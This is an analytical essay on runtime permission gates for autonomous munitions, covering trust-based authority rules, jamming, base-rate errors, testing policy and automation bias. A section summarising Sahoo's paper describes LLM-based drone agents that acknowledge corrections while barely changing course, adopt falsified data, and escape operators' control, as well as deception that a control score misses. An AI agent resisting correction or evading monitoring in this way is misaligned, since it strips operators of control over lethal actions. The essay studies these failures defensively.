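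In an invented example of how the parts could work together, the base is 0.9. The gate is 0 when trust is below 0.4 and 1 otherwise. The damping is 0.7 when trust has changed by more than 0.2 since the last reading and 1 otherwise.

| Trust | Calculation | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Jumps back from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.50 |
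| Falls to 0.3 | 0.9 × 0 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 0 |

With these functions, a sudden return of trust to 0.8 does not restore full authority at once. But the damping lasts only one reading. If trust stays at 0.8 for another second, authority returns to 0.72, so the formula still needs a separate waiting rule.

Because the factors are multiplied, zero trust means zero authority, but above zero a strong factor can still make up for a weak one. If the other factors are equal, a base of 0.9 with trust of 0.6 gives the same product as a base of 0.6 with trust of 0.9. So an excellent operator could make up for doubtful sensors, even though the operator's skill does not help the camera tell a launcher from a bus.

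*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a paper on high-risk AI agents, proposes a list of mandatory conditions for permission to act and objects to any permission that depends on a score alone. If any condition fails, or if nobody can tell whether it holds, the system may not act, however good the rest of the evidence is. Scores remain useful for monitoring and for deciding which cases to send to a person.

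Oktenli's August article is closer to this view than his formula is, because in it he describes mandatory conditions whose failure should take effect immediately. A gate could combine the two ideas by requiring the target's position, type and surroundings to pass separately, and using the authority value only to decide how much the weapon may do beyond that.

The authority value then selects a level. The pitch to DARPA has four levels, designed for a ground vehicle: full autonomy at full speed, restricted operation at half speed, minimal operation at a quarter of full speed with a return home, and a lowest level that switches the motors off. Switching off the motors stops a rover, but it brings an airborne munition down wherever it is, so the lowest level needs a different meaning for each machine. The HMAA technical report has five levels. The rover's project page describes a "six-tier authority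 spectrum" in one place and a four-level scheme in another.

### One series of readings under three rules

According to its project page, the rover drops a level when trust falls below 0.6 and rises again only when trust exceeds 0.8. It must also spend a minimum time at each level before moving up, and it can change level no more than twice in any ten seconds.

The project page leaves the minimum time adjustable, and Oktenli describes the waiting rule in two ways. On the page, the clock measures how long the machine has been at the lower level. In the pitch to DARPA, trust must stay high before the machine may move up. The difference determines whether one clean reading can restore permission.

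The table uses an invented series of trust scores, one per second, for a weapon that may strike only at its top level. The middle rule uses the testbed's thresholds and a minimum stay of four seconds. The last rule uses the same thresholds but requires three readings in a row above 0.8. Neither includes the guard against frequent changes.

| Second | Trust | Single threshold at 0.6 | 0.6 and 0.8, minimum stay | 0.6 and 0.8, three in a row |
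|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | May strike | May strike | May strike |
| 1 | 0.55 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0.65 | May strike | No | No |
| 3 | 0.50 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 0.70 | May strike | No | No |
| 5 | 0.55 | No | No | No |
| 6 | 0.85 | May strike | May strike | No |
| 7 | 0.55 | No | No | No |
| 8 | 0.82 | May strike | No | No |
| 9 | 0.84 | May strike | No | No |
| 10 | 0.86 | May strike | No | May strike |
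| 11 | 0.88 | May strike | May strike | May strike |

With a single threshold, the weapon regains permission four times in eleven seconds. A higher threshold for recovery prevents the false recoveries at seconds 2 and 4. The minimum stay at the lower level doesn't prevent a recovery on the isolated good reading at second 6, because the weapon has already spent five seconds there. Only the rule that requires several good readings in a row prevents it. Oktenli calls for persistent evidence in his August article, so this last rule fits his argument best. His trust score should also rise slowly after a fault, which would smooth out some of these jumps before any threshold is applied.

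The guard against frequent changes could leave a weapon with permission to fire after trust has dropped. Under the middle rule, the weapon loses permission at second 1 and regains it at second 6. If the guard allows only two changes in ten seconds, the weapon would keep its permission when trust drops to 0.55 at second 7, which contradicts the principle of contracting authority at once. The project page does not exempt reductions in authority from the guard, but a weapon would need that exemption.

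If interference is random, even a short run of good readings is a demanding test. Suppose that jamming leaves each reading clean with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. In ten readings, the chance that at least one is clean is 97 per cent. The chance of five clean readings in a row somewhere among the ten is about 1 per cent. A crew that switches its jammer on and off deliberately is not random, however, and can supply five clean readings if it wants to. The rule then makes the crew leave the munition undisturbed for longer, which gives the munition more time to notice that the launcher is a decoy and perhaps to reach its operator. (An enemy who can supply convincing false readings for as long as it likes can satisfy any waiting rule.)

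Oktenli has designed another module, *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), for a weapon that has lost all its authority. It calculates a recovery score from the recent trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the log, confirmation by an operator, whether the anomaly has cleared, and the time since the lockout. The score determines which of four re-entry phases the weapon is in. This uses more evidence than a timer does, but jamming may prevent the operator from confirming. Time alone is weak evidence, since a munition can circle for ten minutes under the same interference. Oktenli acknowledges that the module still lacks, among other things, a proof that nothing can bypass it and tests with real hardware.

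### Slow decline and the effect of history

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a policy like Oktenli's for AI agents, which restricts authority at once and restores it slowly. Its readiness score adds weighted values for trust and stability and subtracts a weighted value for risk. An agent loses authority when its score falls by more than 0.10 in one step. It moves up one level on a six-level scale only after three readings in a row exceed the next level's threshold by 0.05.

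Each of 100 simulated histories included a 20-step period of degraded conditions. When conditions worsened suddenly, the policy cut authority in the same step, while a symmetric policy, which needed three readings to lower or raise authority, took two steps longer. On average, the agent held more authority than its readiness justified for 0.8 of the 20 steps under the policy and 9.8 under the symmetric one.

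The result reversed when Shihab and colleagues spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 steps. The agent then held too much authority for 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 steps under the symmetric policy. Except in a few of the 5-step cases, no single drop was large enough to trigger the restriction, so the agent kept its old level of authority as conditions got worse.

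Oktenli's testbed rule instead compares trust with a fixed level, so a slow decline would remove permission as soon as trust fell below 0.6. But a weapon that started with permission to strike would keep it indefinitely if an enemy degraded its sensors gently and held trust at 0.65. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining a trigger for sudden drops with one for low levels, though they have not tested the combination. Designers could also limit how long a weapon may keep permission while trust is between the two thresholds.

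Hysteresis also means that two identical munitions can circle side by side with trust at 0.7 while only one is allowed to strike, because jamming hit the other a minute ago. Commanders might find this strange. In an example from Shihab and colleagues, two agents with identical trust, stability and risk end at level 0 and level 3 because they started at those levels. An investigator trying to explain a weapon's permission, or an operator trying to predict what it would do next, would therefore need the whole sequence of readings, not just the current ones.

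Slow recovery can still be unsound. In the sudden-decline runs, an average of 55.5 per cent of the upward moves after conditions began to improve happened while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0 per cent under the symmetric policy. The score added several signals together, so the agent could move up when better risk and stability figures offset low trust. A mandatory minimum for trust would have blocked those moves. The experiment used artificial data and no real agent, and the levels carried no actual permissions, so it tested the logic of such rules, not their effect on safety.

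### What Oktenli's own tests measured

Oktenli's evidence is 350 simulated runs across seven fault scenarios, in which his system took far fewer unsafe actions than Simplex switching or a binary (on-off) threshold. This ranking is plausible, since the table above shows how badly a single threshold behaves when readings jump about. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as unsafe.

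The planned rover test counts breaches of the speed and turning limits at the current authority level, not wrongful attacks. This measure suits a graded system, where a command to drive at 40 per cent of full speed is allowed at the half-speed level but is a breach one level down. A binary system has no intermediate levels, so its score depends on which limits the experimenter applies. If Oktenli applies the limits from his model, the binary system will break them whenever it drives at full speed with only moderate trust, even if the rover hits nothing. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their experiment, where they judged excess authority by the same readiness scale that drove the policy.

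The rover also has a component that clamps commands to the permitted range, so a low number of breaches would mainly show that the clamp works and that the level changes quickly enough.

Oktenli also checked a model of the authority rules with TLC, a program that tests whether stated properties hold in every state a model can reach. The check covered 48,751 states and eight safety properties. Such a check can find a sequence of events that no simulation tried, such as one in which the system moves up a level without waiting. It applies only to the rules as he wrote them in the model, and cannot show that a trust score of 0.85 means the sensors are right. The pitch describes the checked design as having four levels, so the result may not apply to the five-level version in the HMAA report, which listed formal proof as future work in March 2026.

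The rover test is meant to show whether the simulated behaviour survives contact with real sensors. Oktenli planned 75 runs, 15 in each of five scenarios: a blocked ultrasonic sensor, a phantom obstacle, a drifting motion sensor, disrupted communications and a combined attack. He set three conditions for success:

- Trust must fall consistently as he introduces sensor faults.
- The rover must commit fewer unsafe actions than a binary threshold would on the same inputs.
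- The rate of unsafe actions on the real rover must be no more than three times the simulated rate.

He deserves credit for fixing these conditions beforehand and stating what would count as failure. But the last condition is lenient. Three times the simulated rate of 3.4 per cent is 10.2 per cent, which may be acceptable for speeding by a small rover but would be a poor standard for a weapon.

No results from the rover appear to have come out by early December 2026, and Oktenli's own accounts of its condition conflict. In the pitch, he calls the rover operational and proposes to run "existing, working systems". The project page lists the design as complete but the purchase of parts and the software work as still under way. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (2026), the technical report he released on 21 March, describes physical assembly as in progress and promises hardware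 results in version 2.0. The more cautious accounts are more credible because they list what is unfinished, while in the pitch he was seeking DARPA's interest.

The plans also differ, as the project page lists seven experiments with at least 30 trials each, or 210 in all, instead of 75. Oktenli has meanwhile extended the approach to other machines. His drone version went through 250 simulated runs in five scenarios, and *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), released in May, applies the approach to swarms with an illustrative simulator and a formal specification. Both add designs, but neither provides the missing physical test.

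### Whether jamming would create safe zones

If a weapon loses permission to fire whenever its evidence degrades, an enemy can protect an area from attack by jamming continuously. Oktenli raises this objection and gives two answers. He argues first that leaving the weapon's permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming. The weapon would attack on the same degraded evidence, which "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

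He also proposes designing a useful degraded mode before the mission. A munition that is not permitted to strike could still navigate, watch, track a target, move, relay data or go to a designated area. A weapon could keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh outside confirmation for others. It should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed.

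For the munition over the valley, with both the link and satellite navigation jammed, a commander might set the degraded mode like this:

| Action | Evidence it needs | Result under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Leave for a recovery area | A rough position from motion sensors | Allowed |
| Follow a launcher | A clear camera image | Allowed |
| Report the launcher | A working link | Not possible until the link returns |
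| Strike a launcher far from the hospital | Agreement between camera and heat sensor, and an accurate position | Allowed only if the camera can fix the position from the ground below |
| Strike a launcher near the hospital | The operator's approval | Refused |

The table shows why the design in his August article needs more than one authority value. A single value that fell with the satellite signal would lower every permission, including those that do not depend on satellites. To withdraw only the permissions that do, the gate has to evaluate the evidence for each action separately.

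The degraded mode makes a jammed munition more useful, but part of the objection still stands. A launcher near the hospital is safe from this munition for as long as the jamming lasts. Following the launcher has limited value if the munition cannot report the launcher's position, and the battery runs down in the meantime. The force may be able to find and destroy the jammer, or attack the launcher with another weapon, but it might not do either before the launcher fires.

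Slow recovery creates a problem that Oktenli does not address. Suppose the munition needs ten consecutive seconds of good evidence before it may strike again. An enemy who jams for one second in every ten can keep it locked out, because it never gets more than nine good seconds in a row. The rule that stops an enemy from restoring permission with a single clean reading therefore also lets the enemy withhold permission by jamming briefly and repeatedly. Requiring nine good seconds out of the last ten would defeat this pattern, but it would also tolerate one bad second that might have been a sign of deception.

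A commander can shrink the safe zone by letting the weapon keep permission to attack more types of target using only its onboard sensors. Those attacks would happen while the enemy was interfering with the weapon and no operator could see or stop them. The commander might accept that for warships in open sea, because few other objects resemble them and few civilians are nearby. For launchers in a valley with a village and a hospital, the commander may instead have to accept that jamming will sometimes protect a real target.

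## What a permission check can and cannot guarantee

A force whose gate withholds permission under jamming will miss some targets. It accepts this because it expects the gate to stop attacks that should not happen, and how many the gate stops depends on what its rules require it to check. A small, well-tested chip can compare the munition's position with a boundary on a map, but it cannot determine whether the man beside the launcher is a soldier, a mechanic whom the army forced to help, or someone trying to surrender.

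### Conditions a machine can settle

Most of the gate's checks have a definite answer once someone has set the limits. They include whether the target is inside the valley, whether dusk has come, and whether the signature on the commander's order is valid.

The law of war also includes rules that are much harder to put into code. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about whether a driver who delivers ammunition is doing so. People may surrender by raising their hands, waving a cloth or climbing out of a vehicle, and soldiers sometimes fake surrender. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but there is no common unit for measuring the two.

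Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a rubric for deciding which rules belong in a runtime check. Koch wrote it for office software, such as an AI agent that orders supplies, and asks six things about each rule:

- Must the control stop the harm before the action happens?
- Can a machine observe the relevant facts beforehand?
- Is the rule precise?
- Does applying it take little social or ethical judgment?
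- Is a mistake hard to undo?
- Will the log show clearly what the control did?

A rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 does well on all six, while a rule that the agent must rank suppliers fairly does badly. Koch would leave fair ranking to careful design, audits and human review.

For a weapon, the questions about timing and reversibility always favour a runtime check, because nobody can undo a death. The conditions differ in whether a machine can observe the facts and whether the rule is precise.

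| Condition | What a machine can observe before the strike | Is the rule precise? | Suited to a gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A navigation fix | Yes | Yes |
| Time | A clock | Yes | Yes |
| Valid authorisation | A signature and an expiry time | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor status | Faults, and disagreement between sensors | Yes, once someone sets the tolerances | Mostly |
| Civilian status | Clothing, weapons, movement | No | Only through a rough proxy |
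| Surrender | Some gestures | Partly | Only as a reason to hold |
| Proportionality | Some of the people nearby | No | No |

Even in the top rows, the gate checks a reading, which can be wrong. If the enemy fakes the satellite signal, the munition can be over the town while its position reading still puts it in the valley.

Koch proposes sending ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person. A munition without a communications link can't do that, so its commander has to make those decisions before launch or have the gate abort.

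### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a runtime check can enforce in principle. The monitors he studied watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. They have no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

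1. Each run of the program passes or fails by itself, without comparison with other runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule that forbids a specified bad event a safety property. "Never strike within 300 metres of the hospital" is one, because a violation can be seen in a single flight and nothing that happens later can undo it.

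"Find and destroy the launcher" fails the second condition, since a flight that has not yet succeeded may still succeed. In Schneider's commercial example of the same limit, a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

A rule that at most one strike in 100 may hit the wrong vehicle fails the first condition, because each munition flies once and no single flight shows whether the rule holds. A gate can therefore refuse particular strikes, but it can't enforce an error rate across a fleet of munitions.

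A monitor cannot enforce some rules even when they meet all three conditions. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing even if it halts the program. Likewise, a gate that can only refuse actions cannot enforce a rule that the munition must be out of the air by dusk. A monitor that can also insert actions, such as a turn for home, can enforce more rules, which is a reason to give the gate control of a recovery route as well as a veto.

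Schneider's analysis also supports Camilla Cooper's proposal to let a machine attack only where it expects little or no harm to civilians. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule the strict one implies. For example, a gate that refused every strike that would harm any civilian would never allow excessive harm.

The stricter rule also blocks strikes that the law would allow, and at the extreme, a monitor that forbids everything satisfies every rule of this kind. The substitution works only if following the stricter rule guarantees following the looser one. The gate can enforce "no strike if the sensors detect a person within the blast radius", but a strike that passes this check could still hit someone the sensors missed.

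Schneider also says that any such monitor must be able to stop the program, must be protected from tampering by the program, and must receive input that correctly and completely reflects what the program does. Separate hardware helps with the first two requirements but less with the third, because a weapon's gate needs accurate information about the valley as well as about the weapon's own software.

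### Why 98 per cent accuracy can mean mostly wrong targets

Take a classifier that is right 98 per cent of the time, both about launchers and about other vehicles. It watches a road on which 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher that the munition may lawfully attack. Of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are launchers, and the classifier correctly flags 98 of them. But it also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 vehicles. Only 98 of the 296 flagged vehicles, about 33 per cent, are lawful targets:

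*(0.98 × 0.01) ÷ (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33*

A munition that dives on the first vehicle its software flags would hit the wrong vehicle about two-thirds of the time. A permission check that tests only whether the label is "launcher" would approve all 296 strikes and log them as compliant with the rule.

The result depends heavily on how common launchers are. The classifier is the same in every row of this table.

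| Lawful targets among the vehicles | Lawful targets among the flagged vehicles |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The classifier now wrongly flags 1 in 50 vehicles that are not launchers. For 95 per cent of its flags on the original road to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,900, with the classifier still catching 98 launchers in 100.

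The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test plans to include accuracy, recall and precision. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct, here 98 per cent. Recall is the share of real launchers that the classifier finds, also 98 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers, here only 33 per cent.

The same classifier's precision changes with the proportion of launchers in the traffic. Testers who drive equal numbers of launchers and lorries past the camera will measure a precision of 98 per cent, but that figure applies only to an equal mix. The manual calls for test data that represents real operations, which for a weapon like this one has to include a realistic proportion of civilian vehicles.

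A commander can make each flag more reliable by limiting in advance where or when the munition is used. Sending it only to a track where scouts have seen launchers, or only during a curfew, raises the proportion of lawful targets among the objects it encounters. The benefit of choosing the track disappears if the scouts were wrong.

The classifier's 98 per cent accuracy may not hold either. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that an AI model's performance can fall quickly in conditions unlike its training data, even when the differences seem unimportant to a person. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Even training on many landscapes may not be enough if engineers then tune and validate the model in only one. If dust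 cut the classifier's accuracy to 90 per cent for both kinds of vehicle, only about 8 per cent of the flagged vehicles would be launchers. The paper adds that such failures can be hard to detect because people cannot easily see what the model bases its decisions on.

### When one cause defeats both checks

A second check can reduce the number of protected vehicles that are wrongly accepted. Suppose the AI and the gate each wrongly accept one protected vehicle in 100, and their errors are unrelated. Both will then wrongly accept the same vehicle in one case out of 10,000.

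Now add a single cause that makes both fail together. It might be a counterfeit navigation signal that both components use, an out-of-date map, or a faulty power supply that corrupts both sets of readings. Let it occur in one case in 200. The chance that both checks fail is then:

*1/200 + (199/200 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0051*

With the shared cause, the failure probability is about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000, or 51 times higher. Making each check ten times more reliable would lower it only from 0.0051 to 0.0050, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Giving the gate a different source of position data would help far more.

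Shared causes can also be harder to see than a common wire. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs of launchers may both mistake the same crane lorry for a launcher, even if they run on separate chips and different companies built them. Their agreement then adds little evidence, though the log would record two confirmations.

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a hypothetical mission in which eight surveillance drones are watching a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an adversary introduces falsified sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three of the drones adopt the false assessment with high confidence. A rule that three drones must agree before a strike would have been satisfied, even though their agreement came from a single deception.

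### How AI agents can weaken human control

Sahoo's drones are AI agents, built on large language models and related software. They turn orders in ordinary language into plans, build up a picture of the situation and coordinate with one another. His paper, published in March 2026, describes six ways in which such systems can weaken human control:

- An ambiguous order can produce a plan that the operator did not intend.
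- An agent can acknowledge a correction and replan in such a way that its behaviour hardly changes.
- The evidence an agent has accumulated can outweigh the operator's assessment.
- Small steps, each one authorised, can add up to something that nobody can reverse.
- During a long mission, the operator's idea of what the agent is doing can become outdated.
- In a group, one compromised agent can set off defensive reactions in the others, until operators lose control of them all.

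Not all of these problems apply to a simple munition. One that only matches camera images against a list of vehicle types has no instructions in ordinary language to misinterpret. These problems matter more for software that coordinates many drones or plans missions.

A permission gate is best at limiting the accumulation of small steps. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget", in which each action has a score between 0 and 1 and the agent must pause for new authorisation once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. A monitor can enforce this limit by keeping a running total, but someone has to decide each action's score.

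The gate protects indirectly against a misread order. If the agent misreads "watch the crossing" as "look for targets at the crossing," each movement it plans may still be within the limits, and the gate will allow them all. The gate can keep the agent inside the permitted area, but it cannot correct the plan to match what the operator meant.

Sahoo proposes a control quality score to detect a loss of control. The score is the lowest of six measures, one for each failure, so a strong measure cannot make up for a weak one, unlike in Oktenli's authority formula. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may take no autonomous action.

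In the river scenario, the score starts at 0.92 and drops to 0.64 when the false data arrives. The commander tells the drones to disregard the supposed target, but one drone redirects only 40 per cent of its sensor time. The score falls to 0.58, which triggers the restrictions. The commander then resets the drone's assessment and blocks the compromised source, and the score recovers to 0.86 by the 45th minute.

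Sahoo made up every number in the scenario, so it illustrates the calculation but is not evidence that the score would work. One of the six measures, which tracks the gap between the agent's beliefs and the operator's, can also miss deception. In the scenario, the gap reveals the false data because the commander doubts it. If the same data had convinced the commander, the gap would have closed and the score would have stayed high even though both the agent and the commander were wrong.

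### What a mathematical proof covers

Oktenli checked his authority rules using formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a design obeys a stated rule in every case. Software either searches every state that a model of the design can reach, as his did, or helps construct a proof.

Schneider describes his monitors as automata, simple machines that move between a set of states, and existing verification tools can analyse them. One of his examples enforces the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads one. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor halts the program if the program tries to send one.

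A permission gate could work in much the same way. It would have two states, "no valid permit" and "valid permit", and would allow a dive only in the second. Verification could show that no sequence of timeouts, restarts and late messages leads to a dive without a valid permit.

But the proof covers only the model, so a gate can follow its verified rules while the camera shows a decoy. The proof also doesn't show that the rule was the right one. If the rule accepts any label with a certainty above 0.9, verification will confirm that the gate applies this threshold, but the base-rate error will still pass through the gate. The chip might also differ from the model because of a manufacturing fault, a translation error in the code or heat damage.

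The proof can also leave out routes to harm that nobody included in the model. Schneider warns that his small monitor works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For a munition, the definition of "strike" has to cover more than the dive command and any leftover test connector, because a munition with a flat battery can fall through the roof of a house without any command.

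Schneider recommends checking a formal rule against the informal requirement by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios and building prototypes. Lawyers and operators could take part, for example by reviewing a list of situations that the gate would allow. They might notice that a hospital's ambulance park is outside the boundary. Engineers could then correct the rule and verify the new version, but the list would still contain only situations that someone had thought of.

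### What the Pentagon requires and what auditors found

Testing has to cover much of what a proof does not cover. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, requires testers to withhold a set of data from the developers. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include conditions absent from that data. Testers examine the AI together with the rest of the weapon and its operators, and live-fire tests must include attempts to corrupt the model's data.

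The manual also covers systems after delivery. Each programme needs a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment that might require new tests, and test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly. These requirements suit a gate well, because its limits are only as good as the error rates that people assumed when they set them. The manual leaves each programme to set its required performance and does not fix those error rates itself.

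As issued, the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover agents like those Sahoo describes, which are built on language models. The department intends to add both technologies once test methods mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026) gives separate guidance on testing autonomous systems during development.

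It is harder to tell how closely practice matches these documents. In December 2025, GAO reported that the department's testing policies were not fully consistent with leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) reviewed ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.

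An official who does not know about monitoring may work in a different office from the people who plan it. The survey also dates from June to August 2025, and GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Still, continuous monitoring is one of the department's aims for responsible AI, and these officials were answering on behalf of their projects.

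Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that those aims come from a memo, not a formal department instruction, KJZZ reports. That makes them weaker than they may sound, but a weapon that DoD Manual 5000.101 covers would need a monitoring plan whatever the memo's status.

If nobody monitors a fielded munition, its classifier's accuracy may fall from 98 per cent to 90 unnoticed. The gate would apply the same threshold, and the commander would draw the same rings on the map. A commander cannot gain a robust understanding of the system's operating boundaries from the gate's log. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that human control over a military AI system depends on such an understanding.

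### The case for an imperfect check

Supporters of a permission gate can accept all these limits and still recommend one. Their best argument is that an imperfect check is still worth having if it prevents some wrongful attacks by catching errors the AI would otherwise have acted on, and does not block too many lawful attacks.

To see how much this could achieve with the 10,000 vehicles on the road, suppose the gate has its own sensor and is also right 98 per cent of the time about both kinds of vehicle.

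| Second check | Launchers it passes | Other vehicles it passes | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate relies on the AI's label | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| The gate's errors are independent | 96 | 4 | 96% |
| Half of the wrongly flagged vehicles also deceive the gate | 96 | 101 | 49% |

If the gate's errors are independent of the AI's, the gate prevents nearly all the wrongful strikes but also blocks strikes on two launchers. If half of the AI's mistakes also get past the gate, it still spares 97 vehicles and blocks the same number of launcher strikes. About half of the remaining strikes would then hit the wrong vehicle, which no commander should accept, but the weapon would still be less dangerous with the gate than without it.

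Some evidence from software agents supports the argument. Koch cites ToolSafe, a system that checks each step an agent takes. When agents were under attack, it reduced their harmful actions by 65 per cent on average, and they completed about 10 per cent more of their legitimate tasks. Koch treats such recent results as signs of what may work, not as settled proof. Oktenli's simulations also favour a gate, but neither set of results involved a weapon choosing between a military target and a civilian vehicle.

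To show that a gate reduces harm, testers would have to run the same weapon with and without it in the same scenarios, using data that the developers had not seen. They would need to measure:

- how many wrongful strikes the gate stops
- how many lawful strikes it blocks or delays until the target has gone
- how often the AI and the gate make the same mistake, compared with what independent errors would produce
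- how these figures change when the opposing team knows the gate's rules

The shared mistakes need the most trials, because they should be rare. If a gate makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to show a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The 75 runs that Oktenli planned for his rover could at best have shown a rate below about 4 per cent.

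Simulation can supply such numbers cheaply, but if the simulated AI and the simulated gate both rely on the same unrealistic model of smoke, that model is a common cause of error in the test. Field trials would have to check the simulation under the conditions where the AI and the gate are most likely to fail together.

Good results on the test range might not carry over to war. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with how a system performs in operations (CNAS 2025). A gate could also change how often commanders use the weapon. If it cut wrongful strikes per mission by 65 per cent, and commanders trusted it enough to fly three times as many missions, total wrongful strikes would rise by 5 per cent. Testers cannot measure this effect before the weapon enters service. The force would have to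 record how many missions it flies, where it flies them and whom the strikes kill, and compare the results with what it would have done without the gate.

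## Whether a person's approval is a real decision

A permission gate that refers a strike near a hospital to the operator protects the patients only if the operator would refuse a bad strike. If the operator approves every request, the gate only delays the strike and records who approved it.

### What a real decision needs

An approval is a real decision if the person would have answered differently had the facts been different. That takes four things:

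- **Time:** the person can look, think and answer before the strike becomes irreversible.
- **Independent information:** some of the evidence comes from outside the software that recommends the strike.
- **Competence:** the person knows what the software tends to get wrong, as well as what a launcher looks like.
- **Freedom to refuse:** a refusal stops the attack and does not count against the person who gave it.

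To make a real decision, an operator needs both information beyond the AI's label and time to use it. An operator who sees only the label can only repeat the AI's judgment, even with an hour to decide, and two seconds is too short to use even excellent intelligence. The log doesn't show either problem. It records that the operator took 40 seconds, but not whether they spent that time studying the image or talking to someone else.

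A force can test its reviewers by mixing known false targets into exercises and counting how many they reject. On the road described earlier, the classifier flagged 296 vehicles, of which 98 were launchers. If a reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong vehicles and 5 per cent of the launchers, about 70 per cent of the approved strikes will be on launchers, up from 33 per cent without review. If the reviewer rejects 20 per cent of the wrong vehicles instead, the figure is 37 per cent. These rejection rates are invented, but they show how much the accuracy of approved strikes depends on how often reviewers reject wrong targets, a rate that few forces publish.

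### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues tested it with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the volunteers answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

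The robot warned the volunteers that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but its opinions were random. In the first experiment, when the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent. When it agreed, they kept their identification 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, close to chance.

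They did keep some judgment. If they had changed 58.3 per cent of their answers without regard to which were correct, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 per cent. Whether they were foolish to give way also depends on how good they could reasonably think the robot was. If a person is right with probability *a* and an independent adviser with probability *b*, the chance that the person is right when the two disagree is:

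*a(1 − b) ÷ [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]*

When an adviser disagrees with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time, the chance that the person is right stays at 72 per cent if the adviser is guessing, but falls to 22 per cent if the adviser is right nine times in ten. Giving way is sensible only in the second case. The volunteers could not tell which case they were in, because they never learned whether their answers or the robot's were correct. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent gave way more often. An operator also cannot tell when to give way to the classifier unless someone supplies its error rate for that road and that weather.

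Volunteers who gave way to the robot had also been less confident at the start. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who stood by their answer. This is a problem for a permission gate, which refers a case to a person when the evidence is doubtful, because that is when people are least sure of themselves and most inclined to defer.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published a larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2024. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

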